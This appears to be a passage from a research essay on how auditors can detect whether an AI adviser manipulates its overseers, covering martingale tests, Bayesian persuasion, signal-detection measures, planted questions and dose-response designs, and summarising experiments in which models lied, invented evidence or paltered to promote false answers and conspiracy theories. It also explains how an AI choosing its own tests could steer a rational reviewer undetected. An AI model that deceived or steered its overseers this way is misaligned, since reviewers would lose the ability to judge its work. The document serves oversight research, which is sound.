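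0.54 × 0.67 + 0.46 × 0.09 ≈ 0.40

Her credence is certain to change, but its expected value equals her current credence, because the possible rises and falls balance when weighted by their probabilities. If she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she would already have a reason to be more confident today. This feature of rational belief is called the martingale property, because a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

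From the overseer's point of view, the property holds as long as her credences are consistent. For it to show up in an auditor's records, she must also be calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the changes she calls 40% likely to be safe are safe. She must also judge the strength of new evidence correctly. If she thought only 10% of unsafe changes passed the test when more did, she would treat each pass as stronger evidence than it is, and her credences would rise on average.

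*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the martingale property to test whether people change their minds rationally, even when nobody knows what they ought to believe. It measures movement by squaring each change in credence and adding the squares, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing her mind by large amounts without becoming more certain is probably not reasoning well.

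Before two tosses of a fair coin, the credence that both will land heads is 0.25. If the first toss is heads and the second tails, the credence rises to 0.50 and then falls to 0, for a total movement of 5/16, measured as the sum of squared changes. Two heads also produce 5/16, and the two sequences beginning with tails produce 1/16 each. The average is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty at the start, 0.25 × 0.75.

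This test is badly suited to drift, as Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge. If every credence in a set of data went from 0.50 to 0.75, the martingale property would fail. But the movement and the fall in uncertainty would both be 1/16, so the test would not detect the violation. To detect drift, the auditor needs a simpler test of whether the average change in credence in the advocated answer differs from zero.

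Their results are a reason for caution about any such test. In predictions by more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that the predictions moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. These were ordinary errors of judgment that no AI adviser was trying to produce, so an overseer may fail a test of rationality without anyone having manipulated her.

AI overseers may reinforce the views they already hold, a tendency He et al. call belief entrenchment. To measure it, they regressed the change in a model's belief on its starting belief and called the slope the Martingale Score. The score should be zero for a rational reasoner. A score of 0.10 means that a model starting at 0.80 would move 0.06 further upward than one starting at 0.20.

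The study tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly it supported each answer. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject had positive scores. On forecasting questions, where the outcomes were known, predictions tended to be less accurate when scores were further from zero.

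None of these models had an adviser arguing for an assigned answer, so the scores don't measure drift toward an AI's position. They show that a model's views can shift predictably without anyone persuading it. If an adviser usually argues for whatever the overseer already leans toward, the overseer becoming more entrenched in its own view will look like persuasion, which is another reason to balance which sides advisers are assigned.

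*BASIL* (2025) sets a stricter standard for individual changes of belief. It uses a language model's own probability estimates to calculate the probability the model should assign to a claim after seeing new evidence, then compares this with the probability it reports. An auditor could ask the reviewer for the same estimates. But if the system has already convinced her that a worthless test is reliable, she could pass the audit by reasoning correctly from that false premise.

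### Why the test fails when the AI picks its side

Suppose the reviewer starts with a credence of 0.50 that each change is safe. The system chooses which side to argue and is right 90% of the time, and she knows this. Learning which answer it has chosen should raise her credence in that answer to 0.90 before she reads any of the argument. The auditor would find an average movement of 40 percentage points toward the advocated position, even though the reviewer has done nothing irrational and the system hasn't manipulated her.

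The martingale property still holds, but it applies to a fixed statement such as "this change is safe". If the system picks "safe" half the time, her credence in that statement rises to 0.90 in those cases and falls to 0.10 in the others, so the average remains 0.50. The advocated position, however, varies from "safe" for one change to "unsafe" for the next, and because the system chooses it knowing which is true, the choice is itself evidence.

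The essay *The Bottom Line* illustrates this with two people who each write down which of two boxes contains a diamond. The curious inquirer first examines the signs on the boxes, so the written conclusion depends on them. The clever arguer writes down the box of whichever owner paid him more, so his conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more.

A coin toss makes the system's choice equally uninformative. If a coin decides which answer the system must defend, and the reviewer knows it, the assignment alone gives her no reason to change her mind. Only the argument can do that. Suppose the system can produce a compelling argument 80% of the time when its assigned answer is true, but only 40% of the time when it is false. A rational reviewer's credence in the assigned answer goes from 0.50 to 0.67 after a compelling argument and to 0.25 after a weak one. Since 60% of all the arguments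 are compelling, the average is:

0.60 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 0.25 ≈ 0.50

The arguments affect her credence even though the average movement is zero. Her average credence in the assigned answer rises to 0.58 when it is true and falls to 0.42 when it is false. Even so, she becomes more confident in a false answer in 40% of the cases where the system has to defend one, because taking evidence seriously sometimes means being misled by it.

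If her average credence in the assigned answers rose to 0.58 overall, she would be giving the arguments more weight than they deserve. The system may have exploited her, or she may be credulous. She may also have doubted what the auditor told her about the coin. An overseer who thinks the system chose its own side will rationally move toward that side, and the auditor could mistake this for a failure of reasoning.

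In ordinary work, the system chooses which answer to argue for instead of having one assigned by a coin flip. The auditor can still separate the effect of this choice from the effect of the argument by asking the reviewer for an extra credence after she learns which answer the system favours but before she reads why. A calibrated reviewer's credence might change a lot when she learns the system's answer. Reading the argument should not, on average, move her credence further toward that answer or away from it, because her credence already reflects the system's choice.

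### Steering a rational overseer with true findings

An overseer can pass the martingale test perfectly and still reach the verdicts the adviser wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who tries to persuade a judge to convict.

Both of them know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge values convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. At exactly one half she is indifferent, and by assumption she convicts. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He chooses which forensic tests to order and what to ask the witnesses, but the law requires him to report the full results honestly. The judge knows how he has designed the investigation and why.

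With no investigation she would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Among 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

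When the investigation points to guilt, half of those defendants are guilty and the judge convicts. When it points to innocence, she knows that the defendant is innocent. She convicts 60 people in 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty. Her average credence in guilt hasn't changed, because 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.30.

The judge's verdicts have drifted 60 percentage points toward the prosecutor's position, but her average credence hasn't moved. She is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone, so only the prosecutor has benefited from the investigation.

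This is difficult to call manipulation under the definitions used here, because the prosecutor deceives nobody and the judge reasons correctly from true, relevant findings. Still, the example shows that honest reports and a rational overseer are not enough to ensure good verdicts. The prosecutor gains an advantage by choosing what to investigate, and an AI system that decides which tests to run on its own code could gain one the same way.

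The example assumes that the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that the prosecutor cannot hide the results. Kamenica (2019) notes that the second assumption can be relaxed, since the outcome is the same if the prosecutor publicly chooses how much he will find out, then reveals only the verifiable findings he wants to. But the judge still has to know how much the prosecutor looked into, and the reviewer often doesn't know how many tests the system ran before it showed her one that passed.

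A stricter standard for approval reduces how much the system can steer the reviewer. Suppose 30% of proposed changes are sound. If the reviewer approves any change she thinks is at least 50% likely to be sound, the system can use the prosecutor's method to get 60% of them approved. If she requires 90%, it can get only 33% approved, and nine in ten of those will be sound.

The developer can also change the system's reward. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that steering can benefit the prosecutor when the judge's action is not proportional to her credence, as with a yes-or-no verdict. If the developer rewards the system in proportion to the reviewer's stated credence, its expected reward is 0.30 whatever tests it chooses, because the tests cannot change her average credence. The system then has no incentive to choose misleading tests, but it has no incentive to choose informative ones either. Rewarding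 the square of her credence would favor informative tests, since the expected reward is then 0.30 for a perfect test, 0.15 for the prosecutor's design and 0.09 for no test.

In a forum thread also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economist suggests using the model to study what people can learn from persuasive AI. The model assumes that the expert tells the truth, and one commenter who replies considers getting an AI to do so the much bigger problem. Another notes that a real AI might get the judge to do something other than update rationally. A reward that rises with the reviewer's credence would reward such an AI for deceiving her.

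Competition between advisers might help. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) extends the model to conversations with several AI systems, none of which fully shares the user's aims. It proves that she can do about as well as with a perfectly aligned system if some weighted mixture of the systems' aims comes close to her own. For the reviewer, one system that gives too much weight to speed and another that gives too much to caution might be enough. If every available system aims only to get its code approved, no mixture of their aims will resemble hers. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies a single misaligned adviser, where competition can't protect the overseer.

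## Experiments with one AI arguing for a true or a false answer

The likelihoods of 80% and 90% in the reviewer's case were guesses, but experimenters can measure such likelihoods if they have an answer key and control which answer the AI defends. For each question, they toss a coin to decide whether the AI argues for the correct answer or an incorrect one. A control group answers the same questions without an adviser. Comparing each condition with the control group shows how many answers the AI's arguments changed.

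A coin flip has to decide which answer the AI argues for, because an AI that chose its own side would probably argue for false answers mainly on hard questions, where it was mistaken. People make more errors on hard questions anyway, so arguments for false answers would look more effective than they are. With random assignment, the questions are equally hard on average whether the AI argues for the true or the false answer.

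### A paid quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) report an experiment of this kind in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. This is the experiment Clark's newsletter described. They ran it in February 2025 and released a first version of the paper that May as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, with Schoenegger as first author.

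They gave 888 Americans a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as New Zealand and "New Tasmania" for the country southeast of Australia. The rest asked for forecasts, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix on a day two weeks away.

A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The others discussed each question by text for at least two minutes with an adviser, who was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 release). For each question, the adviser was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Everyone received £5, and the most accurate quiz takers and most persuasive human advisers won a further £10.

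The researchers told Claude that this was a role-playing game, that it must hide which side it was on, and that it was free to lie. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". When Claude had to deny that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*, it told one quiz taker that the ship was the *Endeavour* and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. An honest but mistaken adviser would not have invented the class, so the experiment measures the effect of an AI lying for a false answer, which may differ from the effect of an honest mistake.

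In a follow-up, another 559 people took the quiz either alone or with DeepSeek v3, a model first released in December 2024. Questions about finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. Both models are about two years old and much weaker than current ones.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 | Human advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when working alone | 70.2% | 75.3% | 70.2% |
| Correct when the adviser argued for the truth | 82.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% |
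| Correct when the adviser argued for a falsehood | 55.1% | 57.8% | 62.4% |
| Share of wrong answers corrected | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| Share of right answers spoiled | 22% | 23% | 11% |
| Errors among switches if half the advocacy is false | 55% | 68% | 50% |
| Errors among switches if a tenth is false | 12% | 19% | 10% |

The last four rows are calculated from the published averages, and Liu and colleagues do not report them. They count net switches because different people worked alone and with advisers. If arguing for the true answer corrected 14 answers in 100 and changed 2 from right to wrong, only the difference of 12 would be visible.

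Advice also made people more confident without making them more accurate overall. Those who worked alone averaged 66.5% confidence, a little below their accuracy. Those advised by Claude averaged 78.9% confidence, but their accuracy was about 69% across true and false advocacy combined.

Liu and colleagues looked for features of Claude's messages that might explain its advantage over human advisers. When they tested five together, only the density of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" still appeared to explain it. This analysis was exploratory, and such words may simply accompany some other persuasive feature. But if emphatic wording does persuade people, it would also help persuade them of falsehoods, since a dishonest adviser can use it as easily as an honest one.

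### What a changed answer tells an auditor

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for a falsehood. The difference between the two effects is well within sampling error. If an auditor knew only that an answer had moved to Claude's side, the likelihood ratio in favour of false advocacy would be 15.1 / 12.2, or about 1.24. The ratio was 1.125 in the reviewer's case, which used invented figures, and is exactly 1 for the human advisers, whose effect was 7.8 points in each direction.

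The comparison changes when each effect is measured against the share of answers it could change. People working alone got 29.8% of answers wrong, so true advocacy could correct at most 29.8 points. It corrected 12.2, or 41% of them. False advocacy could spoil at most the 70.2 points that people got right alone, and it spoiled 15.1, or 22% of them. By this measure, true advocacy was about 1.9 times as effective. This is somewhat reassuring, since it means that correcting a person who is wrong is easier than misleading a person who is right.

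The auditor can't tell from the drift alone how many of the switches are mistakes, because that depends on how often the AI argues for false answers. If it does so on half of 100 questions, about 7.6 net switches would be errors and 6.1 would be corrections, so 55% would be errors. If it does so on a tenth of them, about 1.5 of 12.5 net switches, or 12%, would be errors. Similar amounts of drift would be mostly harmful in the first case and mostly beneficial in the second. To know which case she is in, the auditor must already know how honest the AI is, which is what she hoped to learn from the drift.

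Measuring the drift more precisely would hardly help. An AI whose advocacy had the same effects as Claude's would cause 12.5 points of drift if a tenth of that advocacy were false and 13.7 points if half were. The 95% interval in the reviewer's trial, with 200 exposed verdicts and 200 controls, was 17 points wide.

The difficulty of the questions matters much more. Suppose true advocacy always corrected 41% of wrong answers and false advocacy always made 22% of right ones wrong. On questions that people get right half the time, true advocacy would change about 20 answers in 100 and false advocacy about 11. On questions they get right 90% of the time, the figures would be 4 and 19. The real rates surely vary, but the quiz results show the same tendency. When Liu and colleagues dropped the 12 questions that more than 90% of people had answered correctly on their own, true advocacy raised accuracy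 by 15.3 points and false advocacy lowered it by 10.9. A changed answer on the remaining questions was therefore more likely to follow true advocacy than false. This supports the earlier suggestion that an auditor should be most suspicious of drift where the overseer had little to learn.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Most people in the quiz started with the right answer, so false arguments had more room to change answers than true ones did. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) avoided this imbalance by studying undecided people. The July 2026 revision covers four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. They then talked with a model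 that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes, and rated the theory again afterwards.

An automated fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood. There was no control group, but this is probably not a serious problem, since belief fell by only 1.40 points among the controls in *Just the Facts* who discussed something unrelated.

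| | Rise in belief when the model argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The researchers told the models they could invent evidence, except where accuracy was required. In the first two experiments, GPT-4o shifted people by about the same amount on average whether it promoted a falsehood or corrected one. The newer models shifted people further, but none of Claude, Gemini and Grok showed a large and consistent advantage when arguing for the truth. An auditor who knew only the average shift would learn almost nothing about whether the AI had argued truthfully.

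Very large shifts were more informative. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points toward the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one, so a shift of that size was about 2.3 times as likely to follow true advocacy. The same tendency appeared with the newer models. The misleading AI more often produced modest shifts, which left people thinking there might be something in the theory, and an auditor who started with the most dramatic reversals might miss these.

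Participants' impressions would have misled an auditor. In the first experiment, people rated the AI that promoted conspiracies higher than the one that argued against them for the strength of its arguments (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84), for offering new information, and for being collaborative. Their ratings of bias did not differ significantly. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to the misleading version. One reason may be that each person had picked a theory they found partly credible, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them. Costello and colleagues also report a pooled comparison in which the AI that argued against conspiracies got better ratings, but they don't reconcile it with the rest of the paper. The results from the separate experiments seem more reliable.

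The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI went through the first one's false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the experiment with the newer models, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, but their change of mind persisted.

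Correction affected true and false persuasion differently, so the response to correction may be more useful to an auditor than the original drift. However, the correcting AI had the whole transcript, including the first AI's instructions to mislead, and worked on topics where the facts are well documented. An auditor who could supply corrections of that quality for the reviewer's code would already know which verdicts were wrong. The researchers also measured the effect immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how well a correction works on someone who has relied on a false belief for months.

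### Requiring the AI to use accurate claims

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments made drift much more informative. Its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect against them hardly changed. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that a fact-checking model rated false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Costello and colleagues did not preregister this experiment separately and treat its results as exploratory.

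Part of the reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory as the researchers had asked. This happened in about 15% of cases, often because the model began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, GPT-4o kept 64% of the effect it had without the instruction.

An AI can mislead people without saying much that is false. Even with standard GPT-4o and no instruction to be accurate, belief rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, nearly the same as the average for all pro-conspiracy conversations. The researchers call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Claude Opus 4.6 moved people toward conspiracy theories more than Gemini or Grok did, although only 41% of its supporting claims were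 false, compared with 89% for Gemini and 82% for Grok. An auditor who checked each claim separately could therefore give the more persuasive model a better score.

GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people, even though the researchers had given it the same permission to invent evidence. When assigned to argue for a theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the rest. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points. An auditor who measured drift relative to the assigned side would conclude that people had moved away from GPT-5.2's position, when they had mostly moved toward the position it argued for. Someone has to read the conversations, or have a model classify them, to determine which position the AI advocated.

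The experiment with the newer models also asked people to write an imaginary social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a theory cut the proportion of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for one raised that proportion by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was statistically significant, and by less with Gemini. People seem to have been more cautious about promoting a theory publicly than about believing it. If reviewers are similarly cautious about what they sign, false arguments might raise their credences for some time before affecting their verdicts, which is another reason for an auditor to record both.

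### Planting questions with known answers

Strangers taking a quiz may respond to arguments differently from a reviewer who knows her field and works with the same system every day. The auditor can run a similar experiment on the reviewer by planting questions with known answers among her real ones. For example, the auditor could collect 100 code changes whose safety the company has established at great expense or learned from later events. For each change, the auditor flips a coin to decide whether the system must argue for the correct or incorrect verdict. The reviewer sees these changes in her normal queue, and nothing she approves by mistake goes live.

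These questions measure how often she accepts true claims from this system and how often she accepts false ones, which the repeated January proposals do not. The auditor can combine those two rates with some estimate of how often the system argues for false claims in real work to estimate what share of the changed verdicts are wrong.

An AI overseer is easier to test than a human one because the developer can ask the same snapshot of the model each question twice, once with an argument for each answer.

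### Better judgment or greater readiness to agree

After a few months with the system, the reviewer might accept more of its true claims because she has become better at recognising them, or because she now agrees with nearly everything. Signal detection theory, a framework for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates these explanations using two measures: the share of true claims she accepts (the hit rate, H) and the share of false claims she accepts (the false alarm rate, F).

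Her ability to tell true from false is d-prime. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average strength of a signal and the average strength of noise. Here the signal is whatever makes a true claim seem true to her. At zero she can't tell the difference at all. Her criterion is how much evidence she requires before she accepts a claim, and a negative value means that she leans toward accepting. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

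d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The table shows invented results for the reviewer in January and two possible results for June.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
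| January | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| June, if her judgment has improved | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| June, if she has become readier to agree | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Suppose 90% of the system's claims in real work are true. In January the reviewer would accept about 65% of all its claims. In June she would accept 77% if her judgment had improved and 81% if she had only become more agreeable. The two June figures are so close that it would be hard to tell from her ordinary approval record which change had happened, although in the second case she would accept half of the false claims.

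On the planted questions, half of which have the system arguing for a falsehood, better judgment is much easier to tell apart from greater readiness to agree. Better judgment would leave her total acceptance at 50%, because she would accept more true claims and fewer false ones. Greater readiness to agree would raise it to 67%. The auditor needs a fair number of questions. With 50 true claims and 50 false ones, the 95% interval around a d-prime of 1.0 extends roughly 0.5 in each direction, which is narrow enough to detect a doubling of d-prime but not a small improvement.

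Applying the same formulas to the quiz averages gives a less reassuring result. People who worked alone had a d-prime of 1.06 and a criterion of 0. With Claude, d-prime was still 1.06, but the criterion was −0.40. Someone who gave all of Claude's arguments the same extra weight, whether they were true or false, would produce these results.

Claude was 1.9 times as effective when it argued for the truth, measured as a share of the answers that could still move. A uniform push would also produce that ratio, because people who know an answer are harder to move from it, even if they can't tell a good argument from a bad one. The calculation is rough, because it combines people of different ability and questions of very different difficulty. When the 12 easiest questions were excluded, true advocacy had the larger effect. A uniform push could not have caused that result, which suggests that the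 arguments helped people somewhat on harder questions. With DeepSeek, d-prime was 1.2, compared with 1.4 for people working alone, so its advice seems to have made their judgment slightly worse.

Benk and Miller found a similar change in an experiment with 290 people in Britain. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a given theme linked some of them, and most of them had help from pre-written AI output. An AI recommendation, which was right 70% of the time, lowered their criterion for saying that the theme was present by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Neither d-prime nor overall accuracy differed significantly from those of people without AI, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the change. People who knew more about the task had a higher d-prime but showed no difference in criterion, which suggests that an expert reviewer would be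 susceptible too.

One version of the system made no recommendation and only helped people explore the evidence. Their criterion stayed about where it was without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per question, compared with 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation.

Overseers can also be too reluctant to agree with an AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. The AI's errors were ordinary mistakes, not wrong answers it had been told to argue for. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. They were poor at telling good advice from bad (a d-prime of about 0.4) and mostly kept their own answer (a criterion of about +0.6).

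Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which the person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who never sees the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. The second procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Neither person sees the AI's answer, so a manipulative AI would also be unable to persuade them. But the advantage depends on the AI usually being right, and these AIs were right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who had seen the AI's advice rejected it 80% of the time. Apparently, people tend to make the same mistakes as the AI even when they haven't seen its arguments.

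### When readiness to agree is reasonable

A lower criterion is not in itself a sign of manipulation. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on d-prime, how common signals are, and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the reviewer's d-prime is 1.0, the system is right 90% of the time, and wrongly approving a change is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. She then makes the fewest errors with a criterion of about −2.2, which means accepting nearly all of the system's true claims and about 95% of its false ones.

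This is reasonable, because her own judgment is so weak that she would make more mistakes by second-guessing a system that is usually right. If a wrong approval were nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, her best criterion would return to 0, and she would accept 31% of the false claims. So if the auditor finds that the reviewer has become readier to agree, the next step is to compare her criterion with the system's record and how bad each kind of mistake is. She may have learned correctly that the system is reliable, but she may also have responded to flattery or to a long run of easy cases.

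### From planted questions to questions nobody can check

Results from a planted test apply most directly to questions like the planted ones, but the auditor most needs the reviewer's verdicts on different ones. A company knows the answer to a planted question because somebody found a way to establish it. The reviewer may be able to use the same method, or may have seen similar cases before, so her d-prime on planted changes could be high. On a redesign that no one fully understands, she might have little to go on except the system's argument.

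The forecasting questions in Liu and colleagues' quiz give some idea of how large the difference might be. Nobody knew the answers when people took the quiz, so the researchers treated the recent two-week trend as the "true" side when scoring compliance. Without the forecasts, people gave Claude's answer 94.0% of the time when it argued for the truth and 40.0% when it argued for a falsehood. With the forecasts included, the rates were 88.6% and 45.7%. About a third of the questions were forecasts, so these averages imply rates of roughly 78% and 57% on the forecasts alone.

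D-prime was about 1.8 on questions with known answers and 0.6 on the forecasts. An auditor who had planted only the trivia and used the result to predict how people would handle the forecasts would have greatly overestimated their ability to resist the wrong side. Part of the gap arises because a trend is a poor substitute for an answer key. The trend pointed to the eventual outcome on 14 of the 18 forecasts, and an argument against it was not necessarily a lie. But much of the gap is probably because people already knew some of the trivia, an advantage reviewers don't have on questions nobody can check.

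Planting claims can also change the reviewer's judgments, which it is meant to measure. Suppose half the planted claims are false but only one in fifty of the system's ordinary claims is. A reviewer who catches several falsehoods will reasonably become more suspicious, as the quiz takers seem to have done when their compliance with Claude's false advice fell over the ten questions. She would then apply a stricter criterion to the planted set than she used before the test. Keeping false claims rare would avoid this, but the auditor would need many more planted questions to collect enough false claims. The system may also argue differently if it can tell which questions are planted.

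Questions that nobody can answer now but that can be checked later would be a better match for uncheckable questions. The auditor could have the system argue for a randomly chosen side on whether a redesign will cause an outage within six months, record the reviewer's credence, and score it after six months. Nobody could look up the answer beforehand, so the reviewer would have to judge the argument much as she does in her hardest cases. The auditor would have to wait for the result, and some questions, such as whether a program contains a flaw that no one has yet exploited, might still be unanswered after the wait.

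## What dose-response patterns can show

Planted questions work only where someone already knows the answers. Where no one does, an auditor can still vary how much of the system's advocacy an overseer receives and check whether her verdicts move further when she receives more.

Epidemiologists often rely on dose-response evidence. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. One was a gradient, in which greater exposure goes with more disease. The higher lung cancer death rate among smokers became much more convincing evidence of causation once researchers showed that the rate also rises with the number of cigarettes smoked a day.

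A dose-response gradient helps rule out rival accounts, because many of them don't predict one. If approvals at the software company rose because a manager wanted faster work, they should have risen about as much among reviewers who read few of the system's explanations as among those who read many. But a gradient can't show why exposure raises approvals. Approvals would rise with the number of explanations read whether the explanations taught reviewers about the code or weakened their judgment.

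Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the manager caused the rise, a 47.5% chance that the system caused it through honest explanation, and a 2.5% chance that the system caused it through manipulation. A rising curve is 85% likely if the system caused the change by either means, and 10% likely if the manager did. After finding a rising curve, the auditor should put the manager at 10.5%, honest explanation at 85% and manipulation at 4.5%. The probability of manipulation has nearly doubled, but only because both explanations involving the system have become more likely. Honest explanation is still 19 times as likely as manipulation.

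To learn about the means, the auditor has to find doses for which insight and manipulation predict different curves.

### Why the auditor has to set the dose

Suppose a larger company has 100 reviewers. Fifty of them approve 80% of the system's changes and like its explanations, so they read 20 explanations a week. The other fifty approve 40% and read five. A plot of approval against explanations read would slope steeply upward even if no explanation had ever changed a verdict.

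Measuring each reviewer's change since January removes this problem but leaves others. A training course may lead a reviewer both to approve more changes and to read more explanations out of curiosity. The bias can also run the other way. A stubborn reviewer may argue with the system for an hour, while an easily convinced one leaves after five minutes. Longer conversations would then be associated with less movement, even if every extra minute had some effect.

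The auditor can avoid both problems by choosing the dose at random, for example by giving reviewers 5, 10 or 20 explanations a week. The auditor should compare reviewers by the number assigned, even if some stop early, because the decision to stop may depend on how convincing they find the system. With an AI overseer, the auditor can give one, two, four or eight arguments to fresh copies of the same snapshot.

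*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion so far, which has both kinds of dose. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. They randomly chose how the model would argue, but participants could leave at any point between the second and tenth exchange, and stayed for seven on average. A curve of opinion change against conversation length would therefore mix the effect of talking longer with the reasons people had for staying.

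The format was randomly assigned, however. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more. This is good evidence that more contact caused more movement. It doesn't show which part of the contact mattered, because a conversation takes more time, contains more claims and lets the model answer objections.

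### What a rational overseer's curve looks like

Suppose the reviewer starts with a credence of 0.50 that a code change is safe, and the system gives her three independent arguments that each double the odds. Her odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and then 8:1, so her credence rises to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89. The gains shrink from 17 points to 13 and then 9, although the arguments are equally strong.

If she had started at 0.05, the same kind of argument would have taken her to 0.10, 0.17, 0.30 and 0.46, with each gain larger than the one before. Leveling off is therefore not a sign that she has stopped listening, nor is acceleration a sign that something has gone wrong. Both curves become straight lines when the auditor plots the log odds instead of the credence.

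Repeating an argument should not change the reviewer's position. If she hears the first argument twice more, she should still be at 0.67. There are a few legitimate exceptions, such as when she misunderstood the argument the first time or when the system repeats its conclusion because it has run another test. Otherwise, no new evidence can account for further movement. Movement caused by repetition or a more confident tone alone is therefore stronger evidence of manipulation than a rising curve.

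Rewording an old argument is close to repeating it. Suppose the system first says that a second check does the same work as the permission check, then that the permission check duplicates existing functionality, and finally that removing it would leave protection unchanged. All three claims depend on the same fact, so an auditor who counted them as independent would expect a credence of 0.89 when the evidence supports only 0.67.

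The coin-toss design also lets us predict the effect of repeated arguments. In the earlier example, the system could produce a compelling argument for 80% of true answers and 40% of false ones. Suppose it now makes several independent attempts for the same answer, and the reviewer knows these rates and that the side was chosen by coin toss. Her average credence in the assigned answer would change as shown below, where the last column is for a reviewer who treats every argument as compelling.

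| Arguments read | Assigned answer is true | Assigned answer is false | Average | Reviewer who finds every argument compelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.996 |

More advocacy makes the rational reviewer better at telling true answers from false ones, but on average doesn't move her toward the system's side. The credulous reviewer moves toward that side at the same rate whether the answer is true or false. Real arguments overlap, so the gap would widen more slowly in practice, but the direction should be the same.

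Looking for the widening gap requires an answer key, but an auditor without one can still check whether the average stays at 0.50 as the dose rises.

### More contact

A truthful adviser should shift an overseer's view on any one question quickly at first, then less and less as it runs out of new reasons. If it keeps bringing her new questions, she may keep learning for as long as they work together. The effect of manipulation could grow with contact, because familiarity makes the overseer less careful, or shrink, because she begins to recognise the tricks.

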